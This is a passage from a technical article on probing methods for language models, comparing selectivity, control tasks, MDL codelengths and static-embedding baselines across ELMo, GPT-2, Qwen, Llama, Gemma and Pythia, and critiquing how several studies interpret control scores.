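−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where p(yᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label yᵢ for hidden state hᵢ. A label with probability 0.5 costs one bit. One with probability 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits, and one with probability 0.01 costs 6.6.

The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, though, so the total has to include the bits needed to convey it. A probe that has memorized thousands of separate words takes many bits to convey, however accurate it is. Voita and Titov use two codes, which account for these bits in different ways.

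The variational code sends the probe's weights explicitly. Instead of settling on one exact value for each weight, training finds a probability distribution over its possible values. The total cost is

KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over the weights that both sides agreed on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and E averages over weights drawn from β. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far β has moved from α and gives the code length needed to describe the probe. A weight whose exact value hardly matters can keep a wide distribution, so it adds little to this length. The method also removes units that the probe doesn't need, so the researcher can see how large a probe the task required.

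The online code never sends the weights. Sender and receiver agree on the probe's design, its random starting point and its training procedure, then proceed as follows:

1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without any model, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. Both sides train the same probe on those labels.
3. The sender uses that probe to encode the next block, which brings the total to 0.2% of the data.
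4. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and continue with blocks that bring the total to 0.4%, 0.8% and so on, up to 100%.

When labels follow a general rule, the probe soon needs few bits to encode later blocks, but when labels are random, it needs many bits each time a new word type first appears. Voita and Titov estimate the bits needed to describe the probe alone by taking the total and subtracting the bits needed to encode the labels with a probe trained on all the data.

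### Codelengths for ELMo's layers

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with the default MLP-2 probe. They measured accuracy on the test set, whereas Hewitt and Liang had used the development set. Codelengths are in kilobits, and in each pair the real task comes first and the control task second.

| Layer | Accuracy | Selectivity | Variational code | Online code |
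|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | −2.6 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 5.6 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 7.9 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

Sending the 950,028 training labels without a model would take about 5.2 million bits, or 5.5 bits per label. The variational code for layer 1 is about one-sixtieth as long.

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones. As in the invented text, only the real labels include cases where the word alone doesn't determine the label. But the codelength is shorter for the real labels, at 163 kilobits compared with 267 for the random ones. The probe for the random labels reached its higher accuracy by storing far more. After pruning, it had 214 and 137 units in its two intermediate layers, while the probe for the real labels had 33 and 49.

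Codelength and selectivity rank layers 1 and 2 differently. The real labels have a shorter codelength at layer 1 (85 kilobits, against 103 at layer 2), but selectivity is higher at layer 2. Counting bits instead of correct answers doesn't fully explain the difference, because layer 2 also leads if we subtract the real codelength from the control codelength, by analogy with selectivity. That gap is 385 kilobits at layer 1 and 509 at layer 2. From layer 1 to layer 2, the codelength grows by 18 kilobits for the real labels and 142 for the random ones. As with accuracy, layer 2 leads only when the comparison includes the control task, and it leads because random labels are harder to learn there.

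Codelength does have the advantage of being stable. With one random seed, the probe's accuracy was 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2. Another seed reversed the ranking, with 97.38% and 97.48%. Across five seeds, the codelengths for the two layers stayed well apart. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe designs, with one or two intermediate layers of 50 to 1,000 units. The variational code for the real labels took 82 to 85 kilobits at layer 1 and 99 to 103 at layer 2, while selectivity at layer 2, calculated from their accuracies, ranged from 7.9 to 22.2 points. In all ten designs, layer 1 had the shorter code for real labels and layer 2 had the higher selectivity.

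This is good evidence that part of speech is easier to extract from layer 1, at least with probes of this kind, but it doesn't show why. The probe on layer 1 can also read the word more easily, which may shorten its code. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) notes that scoring a layer and the static embeddings separately penalizes the layer for discarding information about the word. Conditional probing avoids this penalty by giving the probe the static embedding along with the layer. Hewitt and colleagues found that layer 1's lead then shrinks but doesn't disappear.

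Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with an untrained version, in which they replaced the weights above layer 0 with random matrices. On a larger corpus, encoding part-of-speech labels with the variational code took 483 kilobits using the static embeddings, 273 using the untrained layer 1 and 209 using the trained layer 1. Random mixing with neighbouring words therefore achieved about three quarters of the total saving, or about 62% when measured with the online code. Training clearly helps, but much of the benefit of context on this task seems to come simply from having the neighbouring words available.

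Voita and Titov stress that their two codes, variational and online, agree. They do agree on the main rankings, but less closely for layer 2 of the trained model. On coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code for layer 2 was longer for the trained model than for the untrained one (56.8 kilobits against 54.3), while the online code was shorter (55 against 65).

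### Where current models make the word easy to read

ELMo has only two layers above its static embeddings, and in both tests the word was harder to read from the second than from the first. In larger models, researchers have found that the word does not become steadily harder to read with depth.

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) directly measured how easily a linear probe can identify the token at a position. They tested pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two models designed to produce vectors for search and similarity tasks. At each layer, the probe applies a learned linear map to the hidden state, compares the result with every row of the model's input embedding table, and predicts the token whose row is closest.

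Token identity was easiest to decode in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle of the network. It became somewhat easier to decode in later layers, then harder again near the end.

Rizwan and colleagues learn one map for the whole vocabulary, so their probe can in principle identify a token that never occurred in its training text. A probe trained on a control task must instead learn a separate arbitrary label for every word. They also start the map at the identity, which leaves the hidden state unchanged, and lightly penalize departures from the identity. Their results therefore show how accessible the token is in a form close to the input embeddings. A middle layer might still preserve the token in a form that another probe would decode more easily.

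They also ran each layer's hidden states through a benchmark of tasks that depend on the meaning of whole texts, including classification and retrieval. On several kinds of task, performance stalled or dipped in the same middle layers where the token was hardest to read, then recovered in later layers. So a layer can make the word less accessible without making meaning more accessible. This doesn't settle what happened in ELMo, because the benchmark measures the meaning of texts and not parts of speech, but it weakens the assumption that a layer must replace any word information it loses with more abstract information.

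If control accuracy follows the same curve, selectivity should rise toward the middle of a network and then fall, even if the concept is equally easy to read at every layer. Li and Subramani's results can be used to check this prediction.

### Inflection in newer models

Li and Subramani sorted English words into eight inflection classes, such as singular, plural, past tense and the base form of a verb. The table shows their linear probe's real accuracy, control accuracy and selectivity on four of the 25 models. As before, control accuracy is calculated as real accuracy minus selectivity.

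| Depth | BERT Base | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.4 / 58.6 / 34.8 | 93.6 / 80.5 / 13.1 | 91.5 / 85.6 / 5.9 | 91.2 / 87.1 / 4.1 |
| 25% | 97.1 / 48.5 / 48.6 | 97.4 / 50.8 / 46.6 | 97.7 / 59.4 / 38.3 | 97.1 / 45.5 / 51.6 |
| 50% | 97.7 / 42.1 / 55.6 | 96.3 / 39.8 / 56.5 | 96.6 / 42.8 / 53.8 | 97.4 / 49.2 / 48.2 |
| 75% | 96.6 / 37.0 / 59.6 | 97.2 / 50.8 / 46.4 | 97.3 / 44.0 / 53.3 | 97.6 / 50.2 / 47.4 |
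| 100% | 95.1 / 34.2 / 60.9 | 94.8 / 43.6 / 51.2 | 95.8 / 43.5 / 52.3 | 96.2 / 46.5 / 49.7 |

Real accuracy varies by only a few points in each model, while control accuracy varies by more than twenty. Nearly all the change in selectivity therefore comes from control accuracy. In BERT Base, selectivity rises by 26.1 points from the first depth to the last, and real accuracy accounts for only 1.7 of those points.

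Qwen2.5 7B shows the same pattern as ELMo on a larger scale. Between 25% and 50% depth, real accuracy falls by 1.1 points, control accuracy falls by 16.6, and selectivity rises by 15.5. A researcher would pick the layer at 25% depth if choosing by accuracy, but the one at 50% if choosing by selectivity.

Gemma 2 2B shows the reverse. From 50% to 75% depth, real accuracy on inflection rises slightly, from 96.3% to 97.2%, but selectivity drops by ten points because control accuracy rises again. The same probe design predicts a word's base form with 69.4% accuracy at 50% depth and 79.2% at 75%, which suggests that the word itself is easier to read again. This matches the curve that Rizwan and colleagues found in Gemma 3 and other models. Llama 3.1 8B fits that curve less closely because its control accuracy is lowest at 25% depth and changes little after that.

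Accuracy on the real labels improves most clearly in the first quarter of each network, where it rises by 3.7 to 6.2 points. A plausible reason is that these layers add context, which helps show whether "walk" is a singular noun or a base-form verb. But the layers may just have made the classes easier to separate linearly, and these figures aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

Control accuracy may also depend on features of a layer that have little to do with words. Li and Subramani's linear probe is a ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. They use the same penalty at every layer, although the scale of the hidden states differs enormously. In the middle of Qwen2.5 1.5B, some values reach about 8,000, and a single direction accounts for at least 90% of the variation among the vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, it takes 2,051 directions to account for as much, and the largest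 values are only around 30 to 40. Yet control accuracy falls steeply between the first depth and the middle in both models, from 71.4% to 37.0% in Qwen and from 87.1% to 49.2% in Llama. Extreme concentration of variation therefore can't be the general explanation for the drop, though it may affect its size in some models.

High selectivity at a single layer is still evidence against pure memorization. But it is misleading to interpret a rise in selectivity across layers as inflection becoming more strongly encoded.

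### When the word form fixes both labels

Li and Subramani also trained probes to predict each word's lexeme, or base form. In English, the linear probe's accuracy on Qwen2.5 7B was 91.6% at the start, 95.2% at 25% depth, 76.9% in the middle and 78.1% at the end. Selectivity at those depths was −0.6, 9.8, 12.1 and 9.9 points. Li and Subramani describe lexeme selectivity as close to zero overall and conclude that the high accuracy in early layers mostly reflects surface correlations.

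Selectivity is almost bound to be low on this task, because a word's form nearly always determines its lexeme. Someone who sees "walked" can name the lexeme without reading the sentence. The control task also assigns one label to each word form, so both tasks amount to looking up a form in a list. If every lexeme had exactly one form, the real labels would be names for the forms, and the random labels would be much the same names rearranged. The two tasks should be about equally hard for a probe, however well or badly the layer preserves the word.

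Chinese comes close to this extreme, with 11,237 word forms for 11,184 lexemes in Li and Subramani's data. On Qwen2.5 7B, lexeme accuracy in Chinese fell from 98.3% at 25% depth to 82.8% at 75%, so the base form became considerably harder to read. Selectivity, which subtracts control accuracy from lexeme accuracy, did not reflect this change. It was 0.0 at both depths because control accuracy fell by the same amount.

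In languages where a lexeme has several forms, the real task can be easier than the control task. "Walk", "walks" and "walked" share one real label, and if their vectors are similar, learning one helps with the others. Their random labels are unrelated. Selectivity should therefore rise with the number of forms per lexeme, and in five of the six languages it does. These are the results for the linear probe halfway through Qwen2.5 7B:

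| Language | Forms per lexeme | Lexeme accuracy | Lexeme selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | 84.4 | −0.1 |
| German | 1.3 | 81.1 | 10.4 |
| English | 1.5 | 76.9 | 12.1 |
| French | 1.8 | 80.1 | 14.5 |
| Russian | 2.9 | 83.4 | 21.8 |
| Turkish | 3.1 | 87.8 | 0.3 |

Turkish is a serious exception, with the most forms per lexeme but almost no selectivity with the linear probe. An MLP probe at the same depth had a selectivity of 12.8 points, so related Turkish forms do seem to share something that the linear probe missed. Turkish also has by far the smallest dataset, with 20,881 words against 193,320 for Russian, which may leave too few examples of each lexeme for the linear probe to benefit from the similarity. Both explanations are guesses, but the number of forms per lexeme evidently isn't the only influence on selectivity.

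### Changes during training

The same arithmetic applies when researchers compare one layer at different stages of training. Li and Subramani probed saved versions of OLMo 2 7B and found that lexeme accuracy tended to decline as training went on, while lexeme selectivity rose. If real accuracy falls and selectivity rises, control accuracy must have fallen even further. The simplest interpretation is that training made individual word forms harder for a probe to identify, while preserving more of the similarity between forms of the same lexeme. Li and Subramani instead take the rise in selectivity to mean that the model becomes better at distinguishing linguistic features from control tasks.

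Wang and colleagues estimate when the Pythia models learn a concept by finding the interval between saved versions in which selectivity rises fastest. This estimate is informative about the concept only if the rise comes mainly from the real labels, so their comparison of selectivity with the raw probe scores is useful.

The problem largely disappears when memorizing labels doesn't improve test scores. *Where meaning lives* (2026) uses selectivity, with shuffled labels as the control, to find the layers where psycholinguistic properties of words are easiest to read. It evaluates ridge regression by cross-validation on 4,000 words. If no word appears in both the training and the test data, the control score should stay near or below zero at every layer, and differences in selectivity between layers should come almost entirely from the scores on the real labels.

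## When selectivity misleads

The score on a control task's random labels depends on the layer as well as the probe, because the layer determines how easily the probe can read the word. This violates the assumption behind control tasks that the score measures only the probe. Other assumptions can also fail, and some failures make selectivity too low while others make it too high.

### Random labels on an untrained GPT-2

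*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested the assumption that control accuracy measures only the probe. The researchers ran the same part-of-speech probes on GPT-2, a small decoder-only model from 2019, and on a copy with its parameters reset to random values. If the assumption holds, control accuracy should be about the same on both.

Li and colleagues compared three methods. The first was a linear probe, a logistic regression trained on the last layer. The second was an MLP trained on a learned mixture of all the layers above the static embeddings. The third, prompting, gave GPT-2 the sentence followed by the word to be tagged and took its next-token prediction as the tag. This method added no classifier to the model. Li and colleagues trained only a prefix, equivalent to 200 extra tokens at the start of the text, that steered the model toward the right tag.

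The table gives real accuracy, control accuracy and selectivity, in that order.

| Method | Trained GPT-2 | Random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6 / 48.8 / 40.8 | 38.8 / 35.8 / 3.1 |
| MLP | 94.0 / 69.6 / 24.4 | 47.9 / 45.7 / 2.2 |
| Prompting | 94.3 / 74.5 / 19.8 | 13.1 / 7.7 / 5.5 |

On the random copy, control accuracy fell by 13 points for logistic regression, 24 for the MLP and 67 for prompting. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

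On ELMo, control accuracy was instead higher on the untrained network than on the trained layers. This may be because the untrained network kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while the random GPT-2 did not keep its trained embeddings. In both cases, control accuracy changed although the probe design stayed the same.

The two kinds of check also give conflicting results for prompting. It has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, which suggests that it memorizes the most. But on the random copy it barely beats the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, so by that standard it learns the least on its own. Li and colleagues rely on the random-copy check and recommend prompting.

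Their conclusion seems too strong. On the trained model, the prefix learned to produce arbitrary labels for three quarters of the tokens, so prompting can memorize a lot there. Li and colleagues point out that prompting can't simply be less expressive, because it scores highest on the trained model. They suggest that a prefix works by changing the model's own computation, and that noise in a random model prevents this. If so, the low score on the random copy doesn't show that prompting can memorize only a little on the trained one.

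Selectivity is more reliable when a researcher compares two probes on the same layer. Both probes then receive the same vectors, so a gap in control accuracy reflects a difference between the probes. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of linear and MLP probes on ELMo's first layer meets this condition. The comparison on GPT-2 doesn't, because its three methods use different parts of the model.

### A proof that assumes the word is hidden

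Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defend selectivity mathematically in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*. They argue that it is equivalent to a measure proposed by Pimentel and colleagues, the gain from giving a probe the hidden state instead of a vector for the word alone. Their argument depends on an assumption that control tasks violate.

They measure performance by the probe's loss, the average number of bits it needs to encode the correct label. For a real label Y and a hidden state R,

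loss = H(Y|R) + KL_Y

The first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the hidden state is known. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the probe's, and it is zero for a perfect probe. The same formula holds for the control label, C. Subtracting the real loss from the control loss gives selectivity in bits:

selectivity = H(C|R) − H(Y|R) + KL_C − KL_Y

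Zhu and Rudzicz assume that C is independent of R, so the hidden state contains no information about the control label and H(C|R) = H(C). If the random labels also have the same entropy as the real ones, the first two terms become H(Y) − H(Y|R). This is the mutual information I(Y;R), and selectivity would estimate it with an error that depends only on how well the two probes fit.

But the word determines the control label, and the hidden state reveals the word. In decoder-only models, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved, it does so exactly. Then H(C|R) is zero, and what remains is

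selectivity = −H(Y|R) + KL_C − KL_Y

With perfect probes, both KL terms are zero and selectivity can never be positive. In the invented text of 100 tokens, Zhu and Rudzicz's assumption would give a selectivity of 1.15 bits for a layer that encodes only the word, and 1.54 bits for a layer that also resolves every "run" and "love". The correct values are −0.39 and 0 bits. The second layer is ahead by 0.39 bits in both calculations, so the mistake shifts both values equally and doesn't change their order. But it does mean that selectivity with perfect probes is not an estimate of the mutual information.

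Existing results also contradict the assumption that hidden states carry no information about control labels. If that were true, no probe could do better than guessing on new sentences, but Hewitt and Liang's linear probe predicted 71% of the control labels correctly.

Part of the argument holds. Zhu and Rudzicz want to choose the best probe for a single representation, and H(C|R) is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but KL_C does. KL_C measures how badly a probe fails to learn random labels from hidden states, while the corresponding term in Pimentel and colleagues' measure is how badly a probe fails to learn real labels from word vectors. A probe with a narrow bottleneck could easily be bad at learning the random labels and good at learning the real ones. Zhu and Rudzicz dismiss this difference by assuming that the randomized labels and vectors carry no information,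 which is false when each word type keeps its own label or vector.

Their experiments give little support for equivalence. They trained part-of-speech probes on multilingual BERT in more than 10,000 configurations and ranked these by selectivity (measured in accuracy) and by gain (measured in bits). The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish.

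Zhu and Rudzicz nevertheless write that the criteria "highly agree", because these correlations are similar to those between the accuracy and bit versions of a single criterion, which they consider strong baselines. But the baseline correlations were only 0.06 to 0.18. It seems more likely that accuracy and loss rank probes very differently, in which case the experiment can't show whether the two criteria agree. Under both criteria, though, smaller probes were usually better and a little weight decay helped.

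### When the sentence determines the label

Because control labels are the same in every sentence, a probe may score lower on real labels that change with the sentence, even if the layer encodes a lot of context.

The dependency tasks on which Wang and colleagues found negative selectivity are extreme cases. The tasks sorted dependency length into nine classes by direction and distance, and dependency depth into twelve levels. A noun like "dog" can be one link from the root in one sentence and four in another, but its control label is the same in every sentence.

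Suppose a probe gets 50% of depth labels and 85% of control labels right early in training, for a selectivity of −35 points. Later, it gets 60% of the depth labels right, and its control score is unchanged. Selectivity is still negative, at −25 points, which looks like failure even though the probe extracts more about depth than before. These numbers are invented, but Wang and colleagues found the same pattern, with selectivity that rose steadily but was always negative.

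The rise in selectivity is informative because control scores changed very little during training. For many of the twelve tasks, the selectivity curve had nearly the same shape as the raw accuracy curve. In Li and Subramani's comparison of layers, by contrast, most of the change in selectivity came from control accuracy. Researchers can distinguish the two situations only by looking at control accuracy separately.

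Wang and colleagues also checked how much the choice of score affected their main result. They had measured how strongly the model's training loss depended on the directions each probe used, beyond its dependence on the control probe's directions. They then asked whether this extra dependence peaked before the concept became easier to read. When they measured readability by selectivity, the peak came first in 11 of 12 tasks on Pythia-410M and 9 of 12 on Pythia-1B. When they used raw scores, it came first in 10 of 12 on each model. They still advise caution in interpreting results where selectivity is negative throughout.

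On tasks like these, comparing the probe with the best possible word list is more informative. Wang and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement. Their probe read the last token before a verb in Pythia-410M and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. Every sentence had at least one noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". Accuracy was 66.9% for always guessing the more common answer, 84.7% for a word list that stored the most frequent answer for each last token, and about 93% for the probe.

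The word list probably does so well because of how the sentences were chosen. If the noun before the verb usually differs in number from the subject, a singular noun like "cabinet" predicts a plural verb. The probe might apply the same rule to nouns missing from its training data, for which the word list has no entry. Context may therefore explain less than the full eight-point gap, but the comparison is still easier to interpret than selectivity because the word list and the probe predict the same labels.

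### Control scores below zero

The opposite distortion occurs when none of the words or phrases in the test data appear in the training data. Wang and colleagues used such test data in their tasks about how common a token or short sequence is, and the control probes' negative R² made selectivity higher than the real score.

R² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the labels. On new words, a control probe's predictions have nothing to do with the random values it is supposed to predict. If the predictions are right on average, the mean squared error is the variance of the labels plus the variance of the predictions, so

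control R² = −(variance of predictions) / (variance of labels)

A probe that always predicts the average gets a control R² of 0, while one whose predictions have half the standard deviation of the labels gets −0.25. A probe that has closely fitted the random values in its training data tends to make more varied predictions on new words, which lowers its control R² and raises its selectivity. Selectivity can therefore be higher for the probe that memorizes more, although it is meant to be lower.

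These are the R² values Wang and colleagues report for the real labels at the end of training, using the best layer for each task. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much the earlier token adds to the prediction of the current one. For three tokens, it measures how much the first token adds once the second is known.

| Property | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of a token | 0.890 | 0.886 |
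| Log probability given the previous token | 0.835 | 0.824 |
| PMI with the previous token | 0.644 | 0.625 |
| Log probability given the previous two tokens | 0.758 | 0.764 |
| PMI with the token two back | 0.157 | 0.179 |

R² can't exceed 1, but selectivity did on some of these tasks. For a probe with an R² of 0.89, that requires a control R² below −0.11. A negative control R² inflates selectivity, which matters most when the real score is low. If the control R² were −0.2, the probe in the last row, with an R² of 0.179, would have a selectivity of 0.379, more than twice its R².

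When memorized values can't help on the test data, the raw score includes no gain from memorization, so there is nothing to subtract. A researcher who still wants to report selectivity could treat negative control scores as zero.

For pairs and triples, however, the split only prevents the probe from memorizing whole sequences. Every pair in the test data consisted of two tokens that also occurred in the training data. The log probability of a token given the previous one is the sum of two parts:

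log p(current | previous) = log p(current) + PMI

A probe that has memorized how common each token is can predict part of the value for a pair of tokens it has never seen. A control task that gives each pair a random value can't detect this, because new pairs get new random values. One alternative is to draw a random value for each token and label each pair with the sum of its two tokens' values, so that what the probe memorizes about tokens would carry over to new pairs.

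Wang and colleagues included the pointwise mutual information (PMI) tasks because a probe can partly fit the log probabilities by capturing simpler statistics. For token triples, removing the part of the log probability that depends only on the last two tokens reduced R² on Pythia-1B from 0.764 to 0.179.

### Whether memorization should count against a probe

Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks on principle. Their first complaint is that the random labels remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but a control task always gives it the same label. They point out that the best possible solution to a control task needs no learned parameters. It returns the label each word had in the training data and guesses the most common label for new words.

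This is a fair description, and it explains the negative scores on context-dependent tasks. It is less of a problem for positive scores, because ambiguity makes the real task harder. A probe that still does much better on real labels, as the linear probe on ELMo does, has succeeded despite that disadvantage.

A control task can also be made as ambiguous as the real task. In the invented text, "run" was a verb 12 times and a noun 8 times. A researcher could label 12 of those tokens, chosen at random, as determiners and the other 8 as verbs, and do the same for "love". A word list would then be right for 82% of tokens on average, the same as on the real task, so the list's selectivity would be 0 instead of −18. A probe that memorized the words equally well and also resolved every real ambiguity from context would have a selectivity of 18 points.

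The second complaint is that selectivity penalizes memorization, which is a legitimate part of knowing a language. Pimentel and colleagues give word learning as an obvious example and ask why a researcher should prefer a probe that is bad at it.

The best reply is that the language model and the probe memorize different things at different times. During training, a language model may learn that "sheep" can be plural. If this is easy to read from its hidden states, a probe that finds it reveals something about the model. But the probe is also trained on thousands of examples labelled by people. If it memorizes "sheep: plural" from those examples, the knowledge came from the annotators, and the probe could have learned it from any vector that identifies the word, even a random one. Hewitt and Liang worry about this second kind of memorization when they describe a probe that has "just learned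 the task".

Pimentel and colleagues want to estimate mutual information, so it doesn't matter to them where the probe learned to connect a hidden state with a label. If the hidden state identifies "sheep", it is informative about the label. But they acknowledge that Hewitt and Liang's work can also be read as a study of what the model makes easy to extract, and they urge researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously. They observe that a probe given random word vectors would need a training set containing every word in the vocabulary. If hidden states group nouns together, a probe can label nouns absent from its training set.

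Zhu and Rudzicz reply differently. They note that a probe can have a low loss either because the hidden state is informative or because the KL term is small, and they take the second case to mean that the probe has learned the task. But a small KL term only means that the probe's predictions are close to the best possible from that hidden state, which is what Pimentel and colleagues want. It doesn't show whether the probe uses a general rule or a long list of words.

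The distinction between the two kinds of memorization is sound, but selectivity is a crude way to apply it because it measures how much a probe could memorize rather than how much it did. Choosing the most selective probe can also discard real information, and Pimentel and colleagues argue that less accurate probes are more likely to mislead researchers about what a model encodes. The lost accuracy hardly matters for ELMo's parts of speech, where the linear probe was about as accurate as the MLPs, but it may matter for dependency edges, where the MLPs did clearly better. Voita and Titov's codelength partly avoids the choice between selectivity and accuracy by letting a probe memorize as much as it needs to and counting the bits this takes.

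### Random labels for whole examples

A memorized label raises the test score only if the same item also appears in the test data with the same label. Hewitt and Liang's control works because words reappear. Some recent studies cite their method but assign random labels to items that never reappear, so their control scores don't measure memorization.

In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) studied five versions of a vision-language model that produces a series of vectors as intermediate visual reasoning before it answers in words. They trained linear probes to predict the answers (A, B, C or D) to 191 multiple-choice questions. For the control task, they assigned each question a fixed random letter. They scored the probes by five-fold cross-validation, testing each question with a probe trained on the other four fifths of the data.

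Memorizing the random letter for one question doesn't help the probe predict the letters for others. Its expected control accuracy is therefore about 25% no matter how much it memorizes, and selectivity is the real accuracy minus about 25 points.

This control does not even correct fully for guessing. The real answers were A 71 times, B 70 times, C 27 times and D 23 times, while the random letters were equally likely. A probe that always answered A would be right on 37% of the real labels and about 25% of the random ones, so its selectivity would be 12 points even though it ignored the hidden state. Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by drawing control labels in the same proportions as the real ones.

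Zhang and colleagues report selectivity above 25 points for all five versions at the position where the model produces its answer. Real accuracy there ranged from 48.7% to 69.1%, which is 11.5 to 31.9 points better than always answering A. The hidden state seems to contain the answer, but for the version with the lowest accuracy, the evidence is weaker than the selectivity suggests.

They report selectivity below 10 points for every version at the last of the intermediate vectors. One version had a real accuracy of 41.9%, so its control accuracy must have been above 31.9%. That is about two standard errors above the expected 25%, which is possible by chance but unlikely. Comparing the real accuracy with always answering A leads to a similar conclusion without relying on the control accuracy, since 41.9% is only about five points better than always answering A.

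In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) used a different kind of shuffling on small models trained to keep track of a changing state. Depending on the task, the label at each step is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, how many brackets are open, or the order of three objects after a series of rearrangements. For the control, Jiang attached the whole series of labels from one sequence to another sequence.

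The shuffling preserves the relationship between position and label. For example, the first bracket in a sequence always opens, so the number of open brackets at that point is always one. The shuffling breaks every other connection between the inputs and the labels.

| Task | Guessing from position | Control accuracy, range of means | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 50.0% | 49.8–50.2% | 99.97–100% |
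| Open brackets | 24.2% | 24.2–24.3% | 100% |
| Rearrangements | 17.7% | 17.5–17.9% | 93.8% for the transformer |

Control accuracy was about the same at every layer, which Jiang reports as a sign that the probes are selective. But the design practically guarantees this result, because a probe can't predict labels from an unrelated sequence except by position, no matter how well it memorizes or how clearly the layer reveals each token. Subtracting the control score therefore lowers every layer's score by about the same amount.

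The control shows that position can't explain the high accuracy, and it would probably have exposed a leak between the training and test data. A control that assigns random labels to word types would make little sense on the odd-or-even task, because the vocabulary contains only 0 and 1 and neither symbol has a usual label to memorize. Jiang's choice suits the task, but the resulting scores aren't comparable to the selectivity of a part-of-speech probe.

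The control in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* that gives each position a fixed random label is closer to Hewitt and Liang's method. The model's written-out reasoning has a fifth position for nearly every question, for example, so the label a probe learns for that position in training is still correct on the test questions. The control score can therefore rise well above chance, and it measures how well a probe can exploit position.

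Position seems to have helped the study's real probes only a little. Their average AUROC was 0.84 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Their selectivity against labels shuffled within each position implies that the control probes scored about 0.56 and 0.54, slightly above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

### Shortcuts other than the word

Even a well-built control task tests only for the shortcut it imitates. A probe may have high selectivity against a control that assigns random labels to words and still rely on something else that correlates with the concept, such as the format of the task.

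Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model distinguishes arithmetic questions from history questions. All the arithmetic questions are multiple-choice, and all the history questions are open. A small probe reads the hidden state at the last word of each prompt. It scores 98% on the real task but only 55% on the control task, because there are too many different last words for it to learn their random labels well. Selectivity is 43 points, yet the probe may have detected only whether the prompt contains a list of options. The control task can't rule this out because its labels depend on the last word alone, whereas the format is a property of the whole prompt.

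Format might also explain part of a result in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States*. The study trained each probe on one of 25 tasks and tested it on the others. On Llama, the average AUROC was 0.71 when the training and test tasks involved the same type of reasoning and 0.65 when they didn't. On Qwen, the figures were 0.67 and 0.62. The study takes this as evidence that hidden states leading to correct answers share something within each type of reasoning.

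But some of the tasks are versions of the same puzzle: logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects each appear with three, five and seven objects. The versions share wording and answer format as well as reasoning, and they account for 12 of the 92 combinations of training and test task within the same type. If probes transferred between versions as well as they worked on their own tasks, with an AUROC of 0.84, the other 80 combinations on Llama would average about 0.69. So the repeated puzzles could explain roughly a third of the advantage. Other similarities in format could explain more, and the position controls can't rule this out because they compare hidden states within a single task. Testing this would require tasks that share a format but not a type of reasoning, and the reverse.

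Jiang found a subtler shortcut in a task with two types of bracket. The probe had to identify the type of the most recent bracket still open, at points where that bracket had opened at least eight tokens earlier. A probe given only the current token was right 49.6% of the time, and one given only the position was right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Controls for word and position would therefore not have revealed this shortcut. But a probe given only how often each type of bracket had occurred so far was right 75.5% of the time.

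Jiang dealt with this by using a new test set that matched cases with different answers on these counts and on the last four tokens, so a probe using only those clues would be right exactly half the time. On this set, a linear probe on the third of four layers still averaged 96.1% accuracy for transformers trained to predict the bracket type, but 54.3% for those trained to predict only the number of open brackets.

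## Static embeddings as a baseline

Unlike a control task, which replaces the labels, a static baseline keeps the labels and replaces the hidden states with static word vectors. If a probe trained on a layer outperforms one trained on static vectors, the layer seems to encode more about the concept than the word itself reveals. The size of this apparent gain depends heavily on which static vectors the researcher chooses.

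### Choosing the static vectors

There are several options:

- The model's own input embedding, or layer 0.
- A fastText vector. fastText, a method from 2017, builds a word's vector partly from the letter sequences in it, so even a rare word with a familiar ending gets a useful vector.
- A one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position reserved for that word and 0 everywhere else.
- A random vector, drawn once for each word type.
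- The hidden state that the model produces when the word is its entire input.

If every word type has its own vector, then fastText, one-hot and random vectors all carry the same mutual information about the label, which is 1.15 bits in the invented text of 100 tokens. They differ in how much of that information a probe can learn to use from limited training data. A probe trained on the fastText vectors of "hospitalize" and "modernize" may well classify "randomize" as a verb. With one-hot or random vectors, it can only guess, because a new word's vector has no useful relation to the others.

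Pimentel and colleagues measured how much uncertainty remains about an English word's part of speech after a probe reads different kinds of vectors. The remaining uncertainty was 0.39 bits with fastText, 0.64 with one-hot vectors, 0.72 with random vectors and 0.23 with the output of multilingual BERT. BERT therefore seems to add 0.16 bits of information compared with fastText but 0.48 compared with random vectors, so using the weaker baseline triples the apparent contribution of context.

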